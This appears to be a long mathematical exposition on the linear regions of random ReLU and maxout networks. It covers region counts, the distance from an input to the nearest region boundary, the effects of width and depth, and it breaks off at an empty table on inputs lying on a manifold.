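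With 784 inputs and 192 neurons, N is less than d, so the theorem gives only the trivial bound of 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Any better bound must use the network's depth, because a single layer of 192 neurons reaches this one for almost all weights. This holds even if the layer's biases are zero, since the formula for hyperplanes through the origin also gives 2^N when N is at most d.

For the smallest cube, the polynomial bound (16N)^d/d! is less than 2^N, the number of conceivable patterns, only when N is more than about 8.5 times d. An MNIST network, with d = 784, would need about 6,700 hidden neurons before the theorem improved on 2^N.

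The claim that depth makes no difference also fails when there are more inputs than neurons. Consider two layers of 64 neurons with random weights and biases that are symmetric around zero, and at least 64 inputs. All 2⁶⁴ first-layer patterns occur. Where k first-layer neurons are on, their outputs fill the positive part of a k-dimensional space, which the second layer's 64 hyperplanes divide into pieces. Together with the k coordinate hyperplanes, they divide the whole space into C(64+k, 0) + … + C(64+k, k) pieces. Because the signs of the weights are random, each of the 2^k combinations of coordinate signs contains an equal share of these pieces on average. Summing over all first-layer patterns gives about 0.2% of the 2¹²⁸ conceivable patterns.

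A third layer of 64 can multiply the count by at most 2⁶⁴. The running example with 784 inputs therefore has an average of at most about 1.2 × 10⁵⁵ regions, less than a five-hundredth of the single-layer count. Depth does reduce the count, but 10⁵⁵ is still a very large number of regions. The result that gives Hanin and Rolnick's paper its title applies to networks with many more neurons than inputs, or to low-dimensional slices of the input space.

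### Variation around the average

For a single layer, the number of regions has zero variance because random hyperplanes are almost always in general position. Four neurons in a single layer with two-dimensional input, for example, almost always make 11 regions. In deeper networks, the count depends on the weights and biases. In the toy network from the first section, the fourth neuron's boundary is a hexagon and there are 13 regions. If we change that neuron's bias from −1 to +1, its pre-activation is positive everywhere, so only the first layer's seven regions remain.

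Hanin and Rolnick point out that the variance is strictly positive for deeper networks. They believe depth affects the variance more than it affects the average, but they do not prove this or derive a formula for the variance.

The number of regions can vary widely. With two inputs, a network with three layers of 64 neurons has at least 2,081 activation regions for almost all parameters, because later layers cannot remove the first layer's cuts. It can have fewer linear regions. Tseran and Montúfar note that if all the weights and biases of the second layer are negative, that layer outputs zero everywhere and the network has a single linear region. This happens with positive probability, but this network's second layer has 4,160 weights and biases, so the chance that all of them are negative is 2⁻⁴¹⁶⁰.

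The average number of regions limits how common very large counts can be. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. If the mean is about 18,500, at most one random network in about 130,000 can have 2.47 billion regions or more. The same inequality allows one network in ten to have 185,000 regions, so the average alone does not rule out moderately large fluctuations.

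## Expected distance from an input to the nearest boundary

In the running example with 784 inputs, a typical MNIST digit lies about 0.0022 from the nearest region boundary at initialization, or roughly 0.42/N. This estimate treats the neurons as independent. Hanin and Rolnick proved a lower bound that is also proportional to 1/N, but for biases as small as theirs it is hundreds of times too low. Both results use an exact formula for the distance in a given network.

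### Why the distance formula is exact

With the bias included in the pre-activation, the distance from an input x to the boundary of its activation region is

minimum over neurons of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

A first-layer neuron's boundary is the hyperplane where its pre-activation z is zero. The pre-activation changes fastest along its gradient, by ‖∇z‖ per unit of distance, so the distance from an input to the hyperplane is |z|/‖∇z‖.

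A deeper neuron's pre-activation is linear only within a region of the earlier layers. Near x, it equals the linear function z(x) + ∇z(x)·(y − x), which we can extend to every input y. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) write the activation region of x as the set of inputs where all N of these linear functions keep the sign they have at x. Each sign condition defines a half-space, so the region is an intersection of N half-spaces.

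The extended functions can differ from the real pre-activations far from x, but they agree wherever all N conditions hold. The proof is the same layer-by-layer argument used to show that activation regions are convex.

A ball around x lies inside the region as long as it lies inside every half-space. Its largest possible radius is therefore the distance from x to the closest of the N hyperplanes, which is the smallest ratio.

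### A two-layer example by hand

The toy network from the first section has z₁ = −x, z₂ = −y and z₃ = x + y − 1 in its first layer, and z₄ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1 in its second. At the point (−1.5, 2.2), only neuron 1 is on in the first layer, so z₄ = −x − 1 near that point.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (−1, 0) | 1.5 |
| 2 | −2.2 | (0, −1) | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | (1, 1) | 0.21 |
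| 4 | 0.5 | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |

The nearest boundary is 0.21 away, where neuron 3 turns on.

Neuron 4's ratio measures the distance to the line x = −1, which is too small. The neuron's own boundary, the hexagon where z₄ is zero, leaves that line at the corner (−1, 2), and this corner is its closest point, at a distance of 0.54. The ratio can also be too large. Inside the triangle, where the whole first layer is off, z₄ is constant, so its gradient is zero and its ratio is infinite, although the hexagon is only 1.06 away from the point (0.2, 0.3).

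Such errors never affect the minimum, because a neuron's ratio can be wrong only if some other neuron switches closer to x and has a smaller ratio.

Hanin and Rolnick present the formula as the distance to the set where the output's gradient jumps. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) more carefully call it a lower bound on that distance, because neighboring activation regions can share the same gradient. At initialization the difference is negligible unless the layers are very narrow.

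### Computing the distance, and other norms

Lee and colleagues compute the gradients of all the neurons by sending on the order of d specially constructed inputs through the network in parallel, which avoids a backward pass for each neuron.

Croce and colleagues prove that the formula also works for other measures of distance, with only the denominator changed. If the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The shortest route to the hyperplane then changes every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that moves the pre-activation toward zero. For a random gradient with 784 components, this sum is about 22 times the ordinary norm, so distances measured this way are about 22 times smaller.

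When distance means the total change over all pixels, Lee and colleagues test whether all 2d corners of the ball around x share the activation pattern of x, which is enough because the region is convex. When distance means the largest change to any pixel, the ball is a cube with 2^d corners, and they describe the same test as intractable. The closed formula does not require checking corners for either distance.

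### A lower bound from the boundary area

The inputs within a small distance ε of a region boundary form a set called a tube, whose volume is at most 2ε times the boundary area. Each of these inputs lies in a convex region, and the shortest path from it to the edge of that region meets a flat face at a right angle. The input is therefore in a slab of thickness ε on one side of that face. Adding the volumes of the slabs on both sides of every face gives the bound.

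The ten evenly spaced lines in the unit square from the first section have a boundary length of 10, so with ε = 0.01 the tube around them covers 20% of the square. The grid of five by five lines has the same boundary length, but its tube covers 19% because the strips overlap where the lines cross.

If A is the boundary density, at most a fraction 2εA of the inputs lie within ε of a boundary. With ε = 1/(4A), at least half of the inputs are farther away than ε, so the average distance is at least 1/(8A). This is essentially Hanin and Rolnick's argument. We can double the result by using every value of ε instead of just one, because the average of a positive quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds ε:

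average distance ≥ ∫ (1 − 2εA) dε = 1/(4A), with ε running from 0 to 1/(2A).

The average distance from an input to the nearest of the ten evenly spaced lines is 0.025 = 1/(4 × 10), which equals the bound. Therefore, no bound that depends only on boundary density can have a better constant than 1/4.

The previous bound on boundary density, A ≤ N · C_grad · C_bias, then gives

E[distance] ≥ 1 / (4 · N · C_grad · C_bias).

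Hanin and Rolnick state this with an unspecified constant c in place of 1/4. Their proof relies on a lemma about general piecewise flat surfaces, where edges and corners add terms in ε², ε³ and so on. These terms affect only the constant, and they are unnecessary because activation regions are convex.

### A proof for each input separately

The tube argument has a small gap because it counts only the boundary area inside the set K, and an input near the edge of K may be closest to a boundary outside it. The gap hardly matters when K is large, but the corollary uses the same constant for every compact set.

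The distance formula provides a proof without this problem. Write the bias separately again, so that a neuron switches where z(x) = b_z. The boundary is within ε of x exactly when at least one neuron satisfies

|z(x) − b_z| ≤ ε · ‖∇z(x)‖.

With the earlier layers and the neuron's weights fixed, this means its bias falls in an interval of length 2ε‖∇z(x)‖, which happens with probability at most 2ε‖∇z(x)‖ · C_bias. Averaging over the weights and summing over the neurons gives a probability of at most 2εN · C_grad · C_bias that any boundary is within ε of x. The same integral as before then gives the bound with the constant 1/4.

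This version holds at every input, whereas the corollary assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a set with positive volume. The bound therefore also covers images of digits, provided the network's weights and biases are random and independent of the images.

### An error in the printed corollary

In the first version of the paper, from January 2019, Hanin and Rolnick print the corollary as

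E[distance] ≥ c · T · vol(K) / (C_bias · C_grad · N),

where T is the number of breakpoints of the activation function and c does not depend on K. Neither T nor the volume of K belongs in the numerator.

With 784 input dimensions, doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume, and therefore the printed bound, by about 10²³⁶. Actual distances grow at most roughly in proportion to the size of the inputs. The proof takes K to be the unit cube, whose volume is 1, so it does not justify a volume factor.

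The printed formula has T in the numerator, but it belongs in the denominator because more breakpoints mean more boundaries and smaller distances. For example, a neuron with hard tanh activation has T = 2 and switches at two levels of its pre-activation. This doubles the bound on boundary density and so halves the guaranteed distance, whereas the printed formula would double that distance. The argument gives 1/(4 · T · N · C_grad · C_bias).

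The version published in June 2019 corrects the main text. The corollary there covers only ReLU networks, for which T = 1, and contains neither T nor the volume. The appendix's corollary for general activation functions no longer contains the volume but still has T in the numerator, even though the density bound just before it is proportional to T. The end of the proof also omits C_bias, which the corollary correctly includes, and sets ε to a small constant divided by C_grad · N.

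Tseran and Montúfar adapted the corollary to the distance between an input and a classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Their bound also has a constant independent of the set and no volume factor, but it depends on the number of classes instead of the number of neurons.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the average distance. Tiwari and Konidaris (2022), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, describe the result as a bound "above and below" by a constant times 1/N, but Hanin and Rolnick do not state or prove an upper bound.

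The same assumptions do not imply an upper bound of order 1/N. One counterexample is a network with one input and one layer of N neurons, with weights drawn uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1 and biases between 0 and 1. Each neuron switches where its weight times the input equals its bias, so all the breakpoints lie between 0 and 1.12. An input between 5 and 6 is then more than 3.8 from the nearest breakpoint, however many neurons the network has. The lower bound still applies to this network, because C_grad is at most 1.1 and C_bias is 1.

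Even a high boundary density around an input does not guarantee that the nearest boundary is close. If the ten vertical lines in the unit square all moved close to the left edge, the boundary length would still be 10, but the average distance to the nearest line would rise from 0.025 to nearly 0.5. Estimating the distance therefore requires some information about how the boundaries are spread out.

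### Estimating the actual distance

Suppose the neurons' boundaries are independent of each other near an input, and let ρ be the boundary density per neuron there. By the slab argument, each neuron has a probability of about 2ρε of switching within a small distance ε. The probability that none of the N neurons does so is

(1 − 2ρε)^N ≈ exp(−2Nρε).

The distance to the nearest boundary therefore has approximately an exponential distribution, with mean

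1 / (2ρN).

This average distance is twice the smallest possible for the same boundary density, because random placement leaves some large gaps, and a large gap contains more inputs than a small one.

At an MNIST digit, with very small biases, ρ is about 1.19 in every layer, so the mean distance to the nearest boundary is 0.42/N, or 0.0022 for N = 192. The boundary of any one first-layer neuron is typically much farther away, about 0.27 on average, and the nearest boundary is so close only because there are 192 neurons.

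For a single hidden layer, the independence assumption is exactly true at any given input, because each neuron has its own random weights and bias. In later layers, neurons are independent once the earlier layers are fixed, so they are linked only through shared properties, such as the overall size of the outputs they receive. Özkan and Hirsch proved that the relevant variances and covariances converge to fixed values as the layers widen, so with a fixed number of inputs and layers, the exponential approximation becomes more accurate with width. Layers of 64 neurons with 784 inputs are outside that limit, so the approximation remains a heuristic for them.

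The table gives the estimate and the lower bound for the running example. The lower bound uses C_grad = √2 and holds for all inputs.

| Standard deviation of the biases | Lower bound on the mean | Estimate at an all-black image | Estimate at a typical digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000023 | 0.0000061 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1 | 0.00023 | 0.00061 | 0.0023 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0061 | 0.0065 |

With the smallest biases, the estimate at a digit is almost 950 times the lower bound. At a black image, the two are within a factor of three of each other, because nearly all the first-layer boundaries pass close to that image.

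When the biases are very small, the estimate is proportional to the length of the input vector. For a digit with half the average squared pixel value, the mean distance to the nearest boundary is about 30% smaller.

A distance of 0.0022 is less than one gray level in a single pixel (1/255, or about 0.0039). To cross the nearest boundary, so small a change has to point almost directly at it, which typically means changing many pixels at once, so changing one pixel by one level will not necessarily cross a boundary. A line in a random direction through the digit crosses about 6.5 boundaries per unit length, so the first crossing is about 0.15 away on average, roughly 70 times as far as the nearest boundary.

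### Measurements at initialization

Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance at 10,000 random points and averaged the results over 12 independent runs for each network. They drew the points from a normal distribution that matched the mean and variance of each pixel in MNIST. This gives the points the same average squared length as the MNIST images, and the estimate depends mainly on that length. They got similar results with actual training or test images.

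At initialization, the mean distance multiplied by N was the same for all the networks tested. This agrees with the estimate, which for such small biases depends on the number of neurons but not on how they are arranged in layers.

For the running example, the measured range of 0.4/N to 1.5/N throughout training is 0.0021 to 0.0078. The prediction of 0.42/N is near the bottom of this range, which is plausible for the starting value because the distance rises at the beginning of training. The measurements therefore support the estimate, but the range is too wide to test the constant precisely.

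### The spread of distances

An input's distance to the nearest boundary can differ greatly from the average. In one network with four layers of 16 neurons, Hanin and Rolnick found that distances varied over many orders of magnitude at initialization. They suggest that the small distances come from many small regions, which should occur where some neurons have large gradients or sharply peaked bias distributions.

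An exponential distribution already has a wide spread on a logarithmic scale. For a mean of 0.0022, it gives these values:

| Share of inputs | Distance to the nearest boundary is less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00002 |
| 10% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.0015 |
| 90% | 0.005 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

Among 10,000 independent draws from this distribution, the smallest would typically be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the largest about 0.02, a ratio of around 100,000.

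Very small distances occur even when all regions have the same width. If the boundaries are parallel and evenly spaced, the distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is uniformly distributed between zero and half the spacing. The distance is less than 1% of this maximum for one input in 100, and less than 0.01% for one in 10,000. A long tail of small values on a logarithmic plot is therefore weak evidence for small regions.

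Large distances are more informative about how the boundaries are arranged. If the boundaries are evenly spaced, no input is farther from the nearest one than twice the mean distance. If they are placed independently, about 13.5% of inputs are farther away than that, and about 0.7% are farther than five times the mean. If the boundary density also varied strongly between inputs, as it does between a black image and a digit when the biases are small, even larger multiples of the mean would be common.

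## How region size changes with width, depth and input dimension

In the running example, the region boundary nearest to an MNIST digit is about 0.0022 away on average. In a random direction, the first boundary is about 0.15 away on average, and some directions never reach one, so a region has no single radius. Both average distances are inversely proportional to the number of neurons, and to a first approximation it doesn't matter whether the extra neurons add width or depth.

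### Three meanings of "radius"

The distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is the radius of the largest ball centered on the input that fits inside its region. This distance depends on where in the region the input lies, so it can be tiny even in a very large region.

The inradius is the radius of the largest ball that fits anywhere in the region. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, compute it by linear programming. A ball with center c and radius r stays on the region's side of a neuron's hyperplane, where w·x + b ≥ 0, if w·c + b ≥ r‖w‖. These inequalities are linear in c and r, so a standard solver can find the largest r. A network with three layers of 1,024 neurons has 3,072 such inequalities, plus 1,568 that keep the 784 pixels within their range.

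When biases are very small, the region around a digit is nearly a cone. An infinite cone contains balls of every size, so the pixel limits are needed to bound the radius. Zhang and Wu scale pixels from −1 to 1, so no ball within the limits can have a radius above 1.

The third meaning of region size is how far an input can move in a given direction before it leaves the region. In some directions, this distance is large. For each of 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu searched the image's region for the points that the trained network assigned most confidently to each of the ten digits, and recorded the distance to the farthest of these points. The average distance was between 24 and 26 for ordinary networks, at least 12 times the diameter of the largest ball that could fit in the region. With batch normalization, which rescales each layer's pre-activations during training, the average was 7.6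 or 14.9, depending on the learning rate.

### Distance in a random direction

If the boundaries near an input are independently placed with density A, the mean distance to the nearest one is 1/(2A). By Crofton's formula, a line in a random direction crosses A·m boundaries per unit length, where the factor m converts boundary area into crossings and is 0.029 for 784 input dimensions. The mean distance to the first crossing along the line is then 1/(A·m), which is 2/m times the mean distance to the nearest boundary.

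With many inputs, m is close to √(2/(πd)), so the ratio is approximately

√(2πd).

The ratio 2/m compares the average distance to a boundary in a chosen direction with the average distance to the nearest boundary. It is 2 for one input dimension, 3.1 for two, 4 for three, 7.7 for ten and about 70 for 784. In one dimension it is 2 because there is a boundary on each side of the input, and the nearer one is on average half as far away as the one on a chosen side.

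This ratio comes from a calculation, not from a published theorem or measurement. It assumes that the boundaries are placed independently and are isotropic, meaning that they face all directions equally. Without isotropy, some directions may cross few boundaries, and the long distances in those directions raise the average distance. The average number of crossings doesn't depend on isotropy, because a random line meets a surface at the same average angle whichever way the surface faces.

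A single network is never perfectly isotropic. The running example has only 64 neurons in its first layer, so the input can change in 720 dimensions without affecting any of them. Gaines and Bi use this fact in one of their proofs to show that every region extends infinitely in those dimensions. But a random direction almost never lies entirely within them. Its component in the 64 dimensions that affect the first layer typically has about 29% of its total length.

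Training can make the directions of the boundaries less evenly spread. Zhang and Wu found that in trained networks, the hyperplanes around an image had more similar orientations in deeper layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, strengthened this pattern, as did a larger learning rate. Batch normalization brought the hyperplanes closer to right angles with each other.

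The table gives both mean distances for untrained networks with very small biases at a typical MNIST digit, which lies about 9.4 from the origin.

| Neurons | Nearest boundary | First boundary in a random direction | Second distance as a share of 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.0022 | 0.15 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.000042 | 0.0029 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000042 | 0.000029 | 0.0003% |

The smallest possible change to a digital image is to change one pixel by one gray level. In a network with 10,000 neurons, this change crosses about 1.3 region boundaries on average, so even images that differ this little will usually lie in different regions. With a million neurons, it crosses about 130.

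### More inputs

When the biases are negligible, the explicit boundary density of Özkan and Hirsch gives a simple formula for each distance. For an input x and a large input dimension,

nearest boundary ≈ 1.25·‖x‖ / (N√d),

random direction ≈ π·‖x‖ / N.

The distance to a boundary along a random direction depends on the length of the input vector but not separately on the input dimension d. The distance to the nearest boundary in any direction also has √d in the denominator, because with more dimensions the best direction is a greater improvement on a random one.

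The effect of adding inputs therefore depends on how the length of the input vector changes. Scanning the same digits at 56 by 56 pixels instead of 28 by 28 gives four times as many inputs with about the same mean squared value, so ‖x‖ doubles to about 19. For N = 192, the nearest boundary stays 0.0022 away, but the random-direction distance doubles to 0.31. If the input vectors are rescaled to their old length, the random-direction distance stays at 0.15 and the nearest-boundary distance halves.

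### Doubling width and doubling depth

Doubling either the width of every layer or the number of layers at the same width doubles N. When the biases are small and the layers are wide, either change doubles the boundary density and halves both distances. The lower bound on the mean nearest-boundary distance is also proportional to 1/N, so it halves too.

Kogan and colleagues found that larger biases break this equivalence because they accumulate from layer to layer and push deeper boundaries away from the origin. The table applies Özkan and Hirsch's formula to the boundary nearest a digit input.

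| Hidden layers | Neurons | Biases with standard deviation 0.001 | Biases with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 64 | 192 | 0.0022 | 0.0065 |
| 3 layers of 128 | 384 | 0.0011 | 0.0032 |
| 6 layers of 64 | 384 | 0.0011 | 0.0040 |

With the larger biases, doubling the width still halves the distance to the nearest boundary, but doubling the depth reduces it by only 38%. In very deep networks of this kind, the density of boundaries near the data grows like the square root of the depth, so doubling the depth multiplies the density by only about 1.4.

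We can estimate the depth at which this starts to matter. In layer l, the accumulated biases contribute l·s² to the variance of a pre-activation, while a typical digit contributes about 0.224. The two contributions are equal at about the 22nd layer for s = 0.1, but only after more than 200,000 layers for s = 0.001.

The other exception is a deep, narrow network, where the sum of 1/width over the layers in Hanin and Rolnick's gradient estimate is large. This sum is 0.05 for three layers of 64 neurons, but 3 for the same 192 neurons arranged in 24 layers of eight. In the deeper network, gradients vary so much between random networks that their mean length in the last layer is less than a fifth of its value in a wide network.

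When the biases are large, networks with a smaller mean gradient have less boundary between regions. When the biases are tiny, networks with small gradients also tend to have small pre-activations, which partly cancels the effect on the distance to the nearest boundary. In either case, 0.42/N is not a reliable estimate of that distance for a network with small gradients.

Gaines and Bi trained small networks with two to five inputs to separate three clusters of points, then listed every region. Some of these networks have the same number of neurons in different arrangements. In the table, the one-layer figures come from the exact formula, and the others are averages over the trained networks.

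| Neurons | Inputs | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 137 | 135 | 88 |
| 16 | 5 | 6,885 | 5,803 | 1,207 |
| 32 | 2 | 529 | 541 | 497 |
| 32 | 5 | 242,825 | 269,000 | 182,000 |

With two layers, the averages are all within about 16% of the one-layer count. The four-layer networks with 16 neurons have only four neurons per layer and fall far short of the one-layer count, especially with five inputs. With eight neurons per layer, the difference is much smaller. The counts vary considerably between networks, and the standard deviation for the last entry is about 80,000.

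### How many neighbors a region has

Regions become smaller as a network grows, but the average number of neighbors per region hardly changes. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, this average is at most twice the input dimension, whatever the network's width and depth.

Each face separates two regions, so with F faces and R regions the average number of neighbors per region is 2F/R. In the toy network, the three first-layer lines form nine faces and seven regions, an average of 2.6 neighbors. The hexagon adds six faces, and its corners cut each of six existing faces in two. This gives 21 faces and 13 regions, so the average rises to 3.2, still below the limit of 4.

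A new last-layer neuron whose boundary has P pieces adds P regions. It adds P faces, plus one more for every existing face that it cuts. Those cuts are where the pieces of the new boundary meet. The new boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so the same theorem in that lower dimension limits the number of cuts to (d−1)P. The neuron therefore adds at most dP faces for P regions. The count starts from a single region with no faces, so F never exceeds dR.

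The measured averages approach the limit quickly. With five inputs and 16 neurons per layer, the average was 9.0 with one layer and 9.8 with four, and the limit is 10.

In the running example with 784 inputs, each of the 192 neurons can contribute at most one face to a region, so the limit of 1,568 adds no information. Gaines and Bi also proved that every region has at least as many neighbors as the smaller of d and the first layer's width. Every region in this network therefore has between 64 and 192 neighbors. By contrast, in an MNIST network with 10,000 neurons, the average region touches the boundaries of at most 1,568 of them.

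Gaines and Bi also studied the number of boundaries crossed on the shortest route between the two most widely separated regions. For ℓ layers of at most m neurons, this number is at most on the order of m^ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. The measured values were far lower. With four layers of 16 neurons, going from two inputs to five raised the number of regions from about 2,100 to five million, but the number of boundaries crossed fell from about 81 to 71.

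### Why a random input is in an unusually large region

Suppose a boundary cuts a line segment of length 1 into pieces of 0.9 and 0.1. The average piece has length 0.5, but a random point falls in the longer piece 90% of the time, so the average length of the piece containing it is 0.82. This size bias affects any measurement that chooses regions by sampling inputs.

The strength of this effect is easiest to calculate for random flat hyperplanes spread evenly through space. Mathematicians distinguish the typical cell, which represents an average over all cells, from the zero cell, which contains the origin. Because the hyperplanes are spread evenly, the origin is no different from any other fixed point. *On the volume of the zero cell (2012)* studies the size of the zero cell.

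The zero cell's mean volume is 2 times the typical cell's with one input, 4.9 times with two, 13 times with three and about 23,000 times with ten. With many inputs, the factor grows roughly like π^d. Because volume is proportional to the d-th power of length, a factor of π^d corresponds to a region only about three times as wide in every direction.

*Poisson polyhedra in high dimensions (2014)* compared the mean surface area of high-dimensional zero cells with their mean volume and found that the cells are also far from round. This fits the finding that the nearest boundary is much closer than the first boundary in a random direction.

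In the same model, the inradius of a typical region has the same distribution as a random input's distance to the nearest boundary, with a mean of 1/(2A). The largest ball in a region touches d + 1 hyperplanes. Moving all of them outward by the same amount increases the ball's radius by that amount, and evenly spread hyperplanes are just as likely to be in the new positions. Larger balls are rarer only because no other hyperplane may cut them, which has probability exp(−2Ar) for a ball of radius r. An input is usually off-center in its region, but size bias means that the region is usually larger than average, and the two effects cancel exactly.

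Size bias may also explain part of a result from Gaines and Bi, who examined networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs and California house prices. For the two image tasks, they used a layer with only five or ten features as the input. Regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d neighbors, which is above the limit for the average region. Gaines and Bi leave the cause open. But even without training, when random lines divide the plane, the region containing a given point has 4.9 sides on average, compared with 4 for a typical region. Real data are not spread evenly through the input space, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect comes from training.

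### Volume is a poor guide to radius

Gaines and Bi's volume measurements seem to contradict the rule that more neurons mean smaller regions. With two inputs and layers of 16 neurons, the mean area of the bounded regions rose from 3.3 with one layer to 28 with four, while the number of regions rose from 137 to about 2,100. With five inputs, the mean volume rose from 4.4 to 153.

The location of the regions explains the contradiction. Multiplying the mean area by the number of bounded regions gives a total area of about 350 for one layer and 56,000 for four. The centers of the data clusters all lay in a square with an area of 100. Regions far from the data therefore account for most of the mean area, and deeper networks enclose these regions while shallower ones leave them unbounded.

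The average also omits unbounded regions. Regions containing data were more likely than regions in general to be unbounded in both image-classification networks, but less likely in the house-price network.

Even for a single bounded region, volume is a poor guide to the inradius. A five-dimensional box with four sides of length 1 and one of length 0.01 has a volume of 0.01 and an inradius of 0.005. A five-dimensional cube with the same volume has sides of about 0.4 and an inradius of about 0.2, 40 times as large. Gaines and Bi could compute both quantities for every bounded region in the MNIST network, and found that the two were not closely correlated.

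## Results for other architectures and for inputs on a manifold

The bounds on boundary area and on distance to the nearest boundary require little more than a random bias for each neuron and bounded gradients, so they extend to most piecewise linear networks, including convolutional and residual ones. The bound on the number of regions is harder to extend because proving it also requires limiting how often several boundaries meet at a point.

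### Maxout networks

A maxout unit of rank K computes K linear functions of its inputs, each with its own weights and bias, and outputs the largest. A ReLU is the case K = 2 with one of the functions fixed at zero. The output changes slope wherever the two largest functions tie.

Tseran and Montúfar adapted both of Hanin and Rolnick's upper bounds to networks of N such units. The boundary density is at most

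K(K−1) · N · C_grad · C_bias.

There are K(K−1)/2 pairs of functions that can tie, and the remaining factor of 2 allows for the gradient of a difference between two functions. For N ≥ d and a large enough cube, the expected number of activation regions per unit volume is at most

(32 · C_grad · C_bias · K · N)^d · C(dK, 2d) / d!.

For a fixed number of inputs d, the bound grows like N^d in the number of units N and like K^(3d) in the rank K. With two inputs, doubling N multiplies the bound by 4, and doubling a large K multiplies it by about 64.

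The true dependence on K can be much weaker, because a tie between two functions only matters where the other K−2 are smaller. Take a rank-3 unit with one input and normally distributed weights and biases. Its three lines cross at three points. The lines with the largest and smallest slopes always appear in the maximum, at the far right and far left. The third appears only if it passes above the point where those two cross, which by symmetry has probability 1/2. The unit therefore has 1.5 breakpoints on average, not 3. The same calculation for higher ranks gives:

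| Rank K | Pairs of functions | Average breakpoints per unit on a line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.7 |

Tseran and Montúfar prove a version of this for any number of inputs d. If the weights and biases are standard normal, the expected number of regions of a single unit grows no faster than (log K)^(d/2). Each of the K functions can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its weights and bias. A function is the largest somewhere only if its point is a corner on the upper side of the convex hull of all K points, and most normally distributed points lie inside the hull.

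Unlike ReLU layers, maxout layers cannot go dead, so for almost all parameters a maxout network has at least as many linear regions as a single ReLU layer with the same width as the maxout network's first layer.

In Tseran and Montúfar's experiments with two inputs and rank 2, the number of regions grew like N²/2 up to a constant. At high ranks, deeper networks sometimes had fewer regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the count rises substantially with depth in random networks of width 10, but the deeper networks also had more neurons. The count also varied more between initializations as depth increased, which fits Hanin and Rolnick's belief that depth mainly affects the variance.

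The maxout bounds are independent of depth only if C_grad is, and this is less settled than for ReLU networks. The function that attains the maximum tends to have weights aligned with the input, so the distribution of the gradient depends on the input. Tseran and Montúfar (2023), in *Expected Gradients of Maxout Networks and Consequences to Parameter Initialization*, recommend a weight variance of 0.556/n for rank 5, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. At this variance, their proven bound on C_grad grows by a factor of 1.67 per hidden layer, or about 165 over ten layers. Gradients stayed stable in their simulations of wide networks at the same variance, so the growth is probably an artifact of the proof.

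### Any piecewise linear network, along a path

In *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2022) cover all continuous piecewise linear activation functions, including those with several inputs. They count breakpoints along a path of straight segments, so they don't have to analyze the geometry of whole regions.

Let λ be the largest expected number of breakpoints per unit length that one unit can produce on any path. A layer of W units then adds at most λW per unit length of the path that reaches it. The earlier layers may have stretched that path, so suppose they lengthen it on average by a factor of at most D. Adding up L layers gives an expected density of at most

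λ · W · L · max(D, 1).

Width, depth and the complexity of the activation function (through λ) therefore all enter as simple factors. In the worst case, if each unit has κ linear regions, the upper bound on the number of regions is instead (κW)^(Ld), with depth in the exponent.

The condition on D keeps the bound from growing exponentially with depth. If we know only that each layer stretches paths by a factor of at most D₀, the depth L in the bound becomes 1 + D₀ + D₀² + … + D₀^(L−1), which grows exponentially in L when D₀ is above 1. He initialization avoids this growth for ReLU networks because it approximately preserves length.

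For a ReLU with normal weights and biases, λ is at most σ_w/(πσ_b), where σ_w and σ_b are the standard deviations of the weights and biases. Applying the argument layer by layer to the running example, with one input and biases of standard deviation 1, gives at most 86 breakpoints per unit length, or 173 between −1 and 1. The wide-network formula gives 99 for the same interval. The bound is higher because it uses each neuron's peak density everywhere.

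For a maxout unit of rank K, Goujon and colleagues multiply the ReLU value by √2 · K(K−1)/2 and conjecture that a bound linear in K exists. With normal weights and biases, the averages in the table above give a better bound. They apply to a unit in any layer because the unit receives a path made of straight segments. At rank 5, the factor is 2.1 instead of 14.

The number of linear regions of an activation function can also be a poor guide to λ. GroupSort, which sorts its inputs within small groups, has 120 regions for a group of five, one for each ordering. But a straight line meets at most 11 of these regions, because each of the ten pairs of inputs can swap order at most once along the line.

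The proof requires the parameters of different layers to be independent, which is true at initialization but not after training.

### Inputs on a curved surface

Images of digits or faces fill only a small part of the input space. They are often modeled as points on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Hanin and Rolnick noted that their one-dimensional result holds along any fixed curve, and Tiwari and Konidaris later extended the boundary-area formula to manifolds of any dimension.

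The formula stays the same except that the integral runs over the surface and the gradient ∇z is replaced by its projection onto the directions tangent to the surface. The projection is enough because a neuron's steepness in other directions has no effect on inputs that stay on the surface. The formula then gives the expected (m−1)-dimensional area of boundary within the surface.

If the gradient points in a random direction, projection leaves about m/d of its squared length, which shortens it considerably when m is small. The table applies this to the running example with small biases, at a typical MNIST digit. The calculation assumes that the surface is flat near the digit, that the boundaries are placed independently, and that the tangent directions are perpendicular to the ray from the origin (except in the last row, where they fill the whole space).

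| Dimension of the surface | Boundary density within the surface | Mean distance to the nearest boundary along the surface |
|---|---|---|
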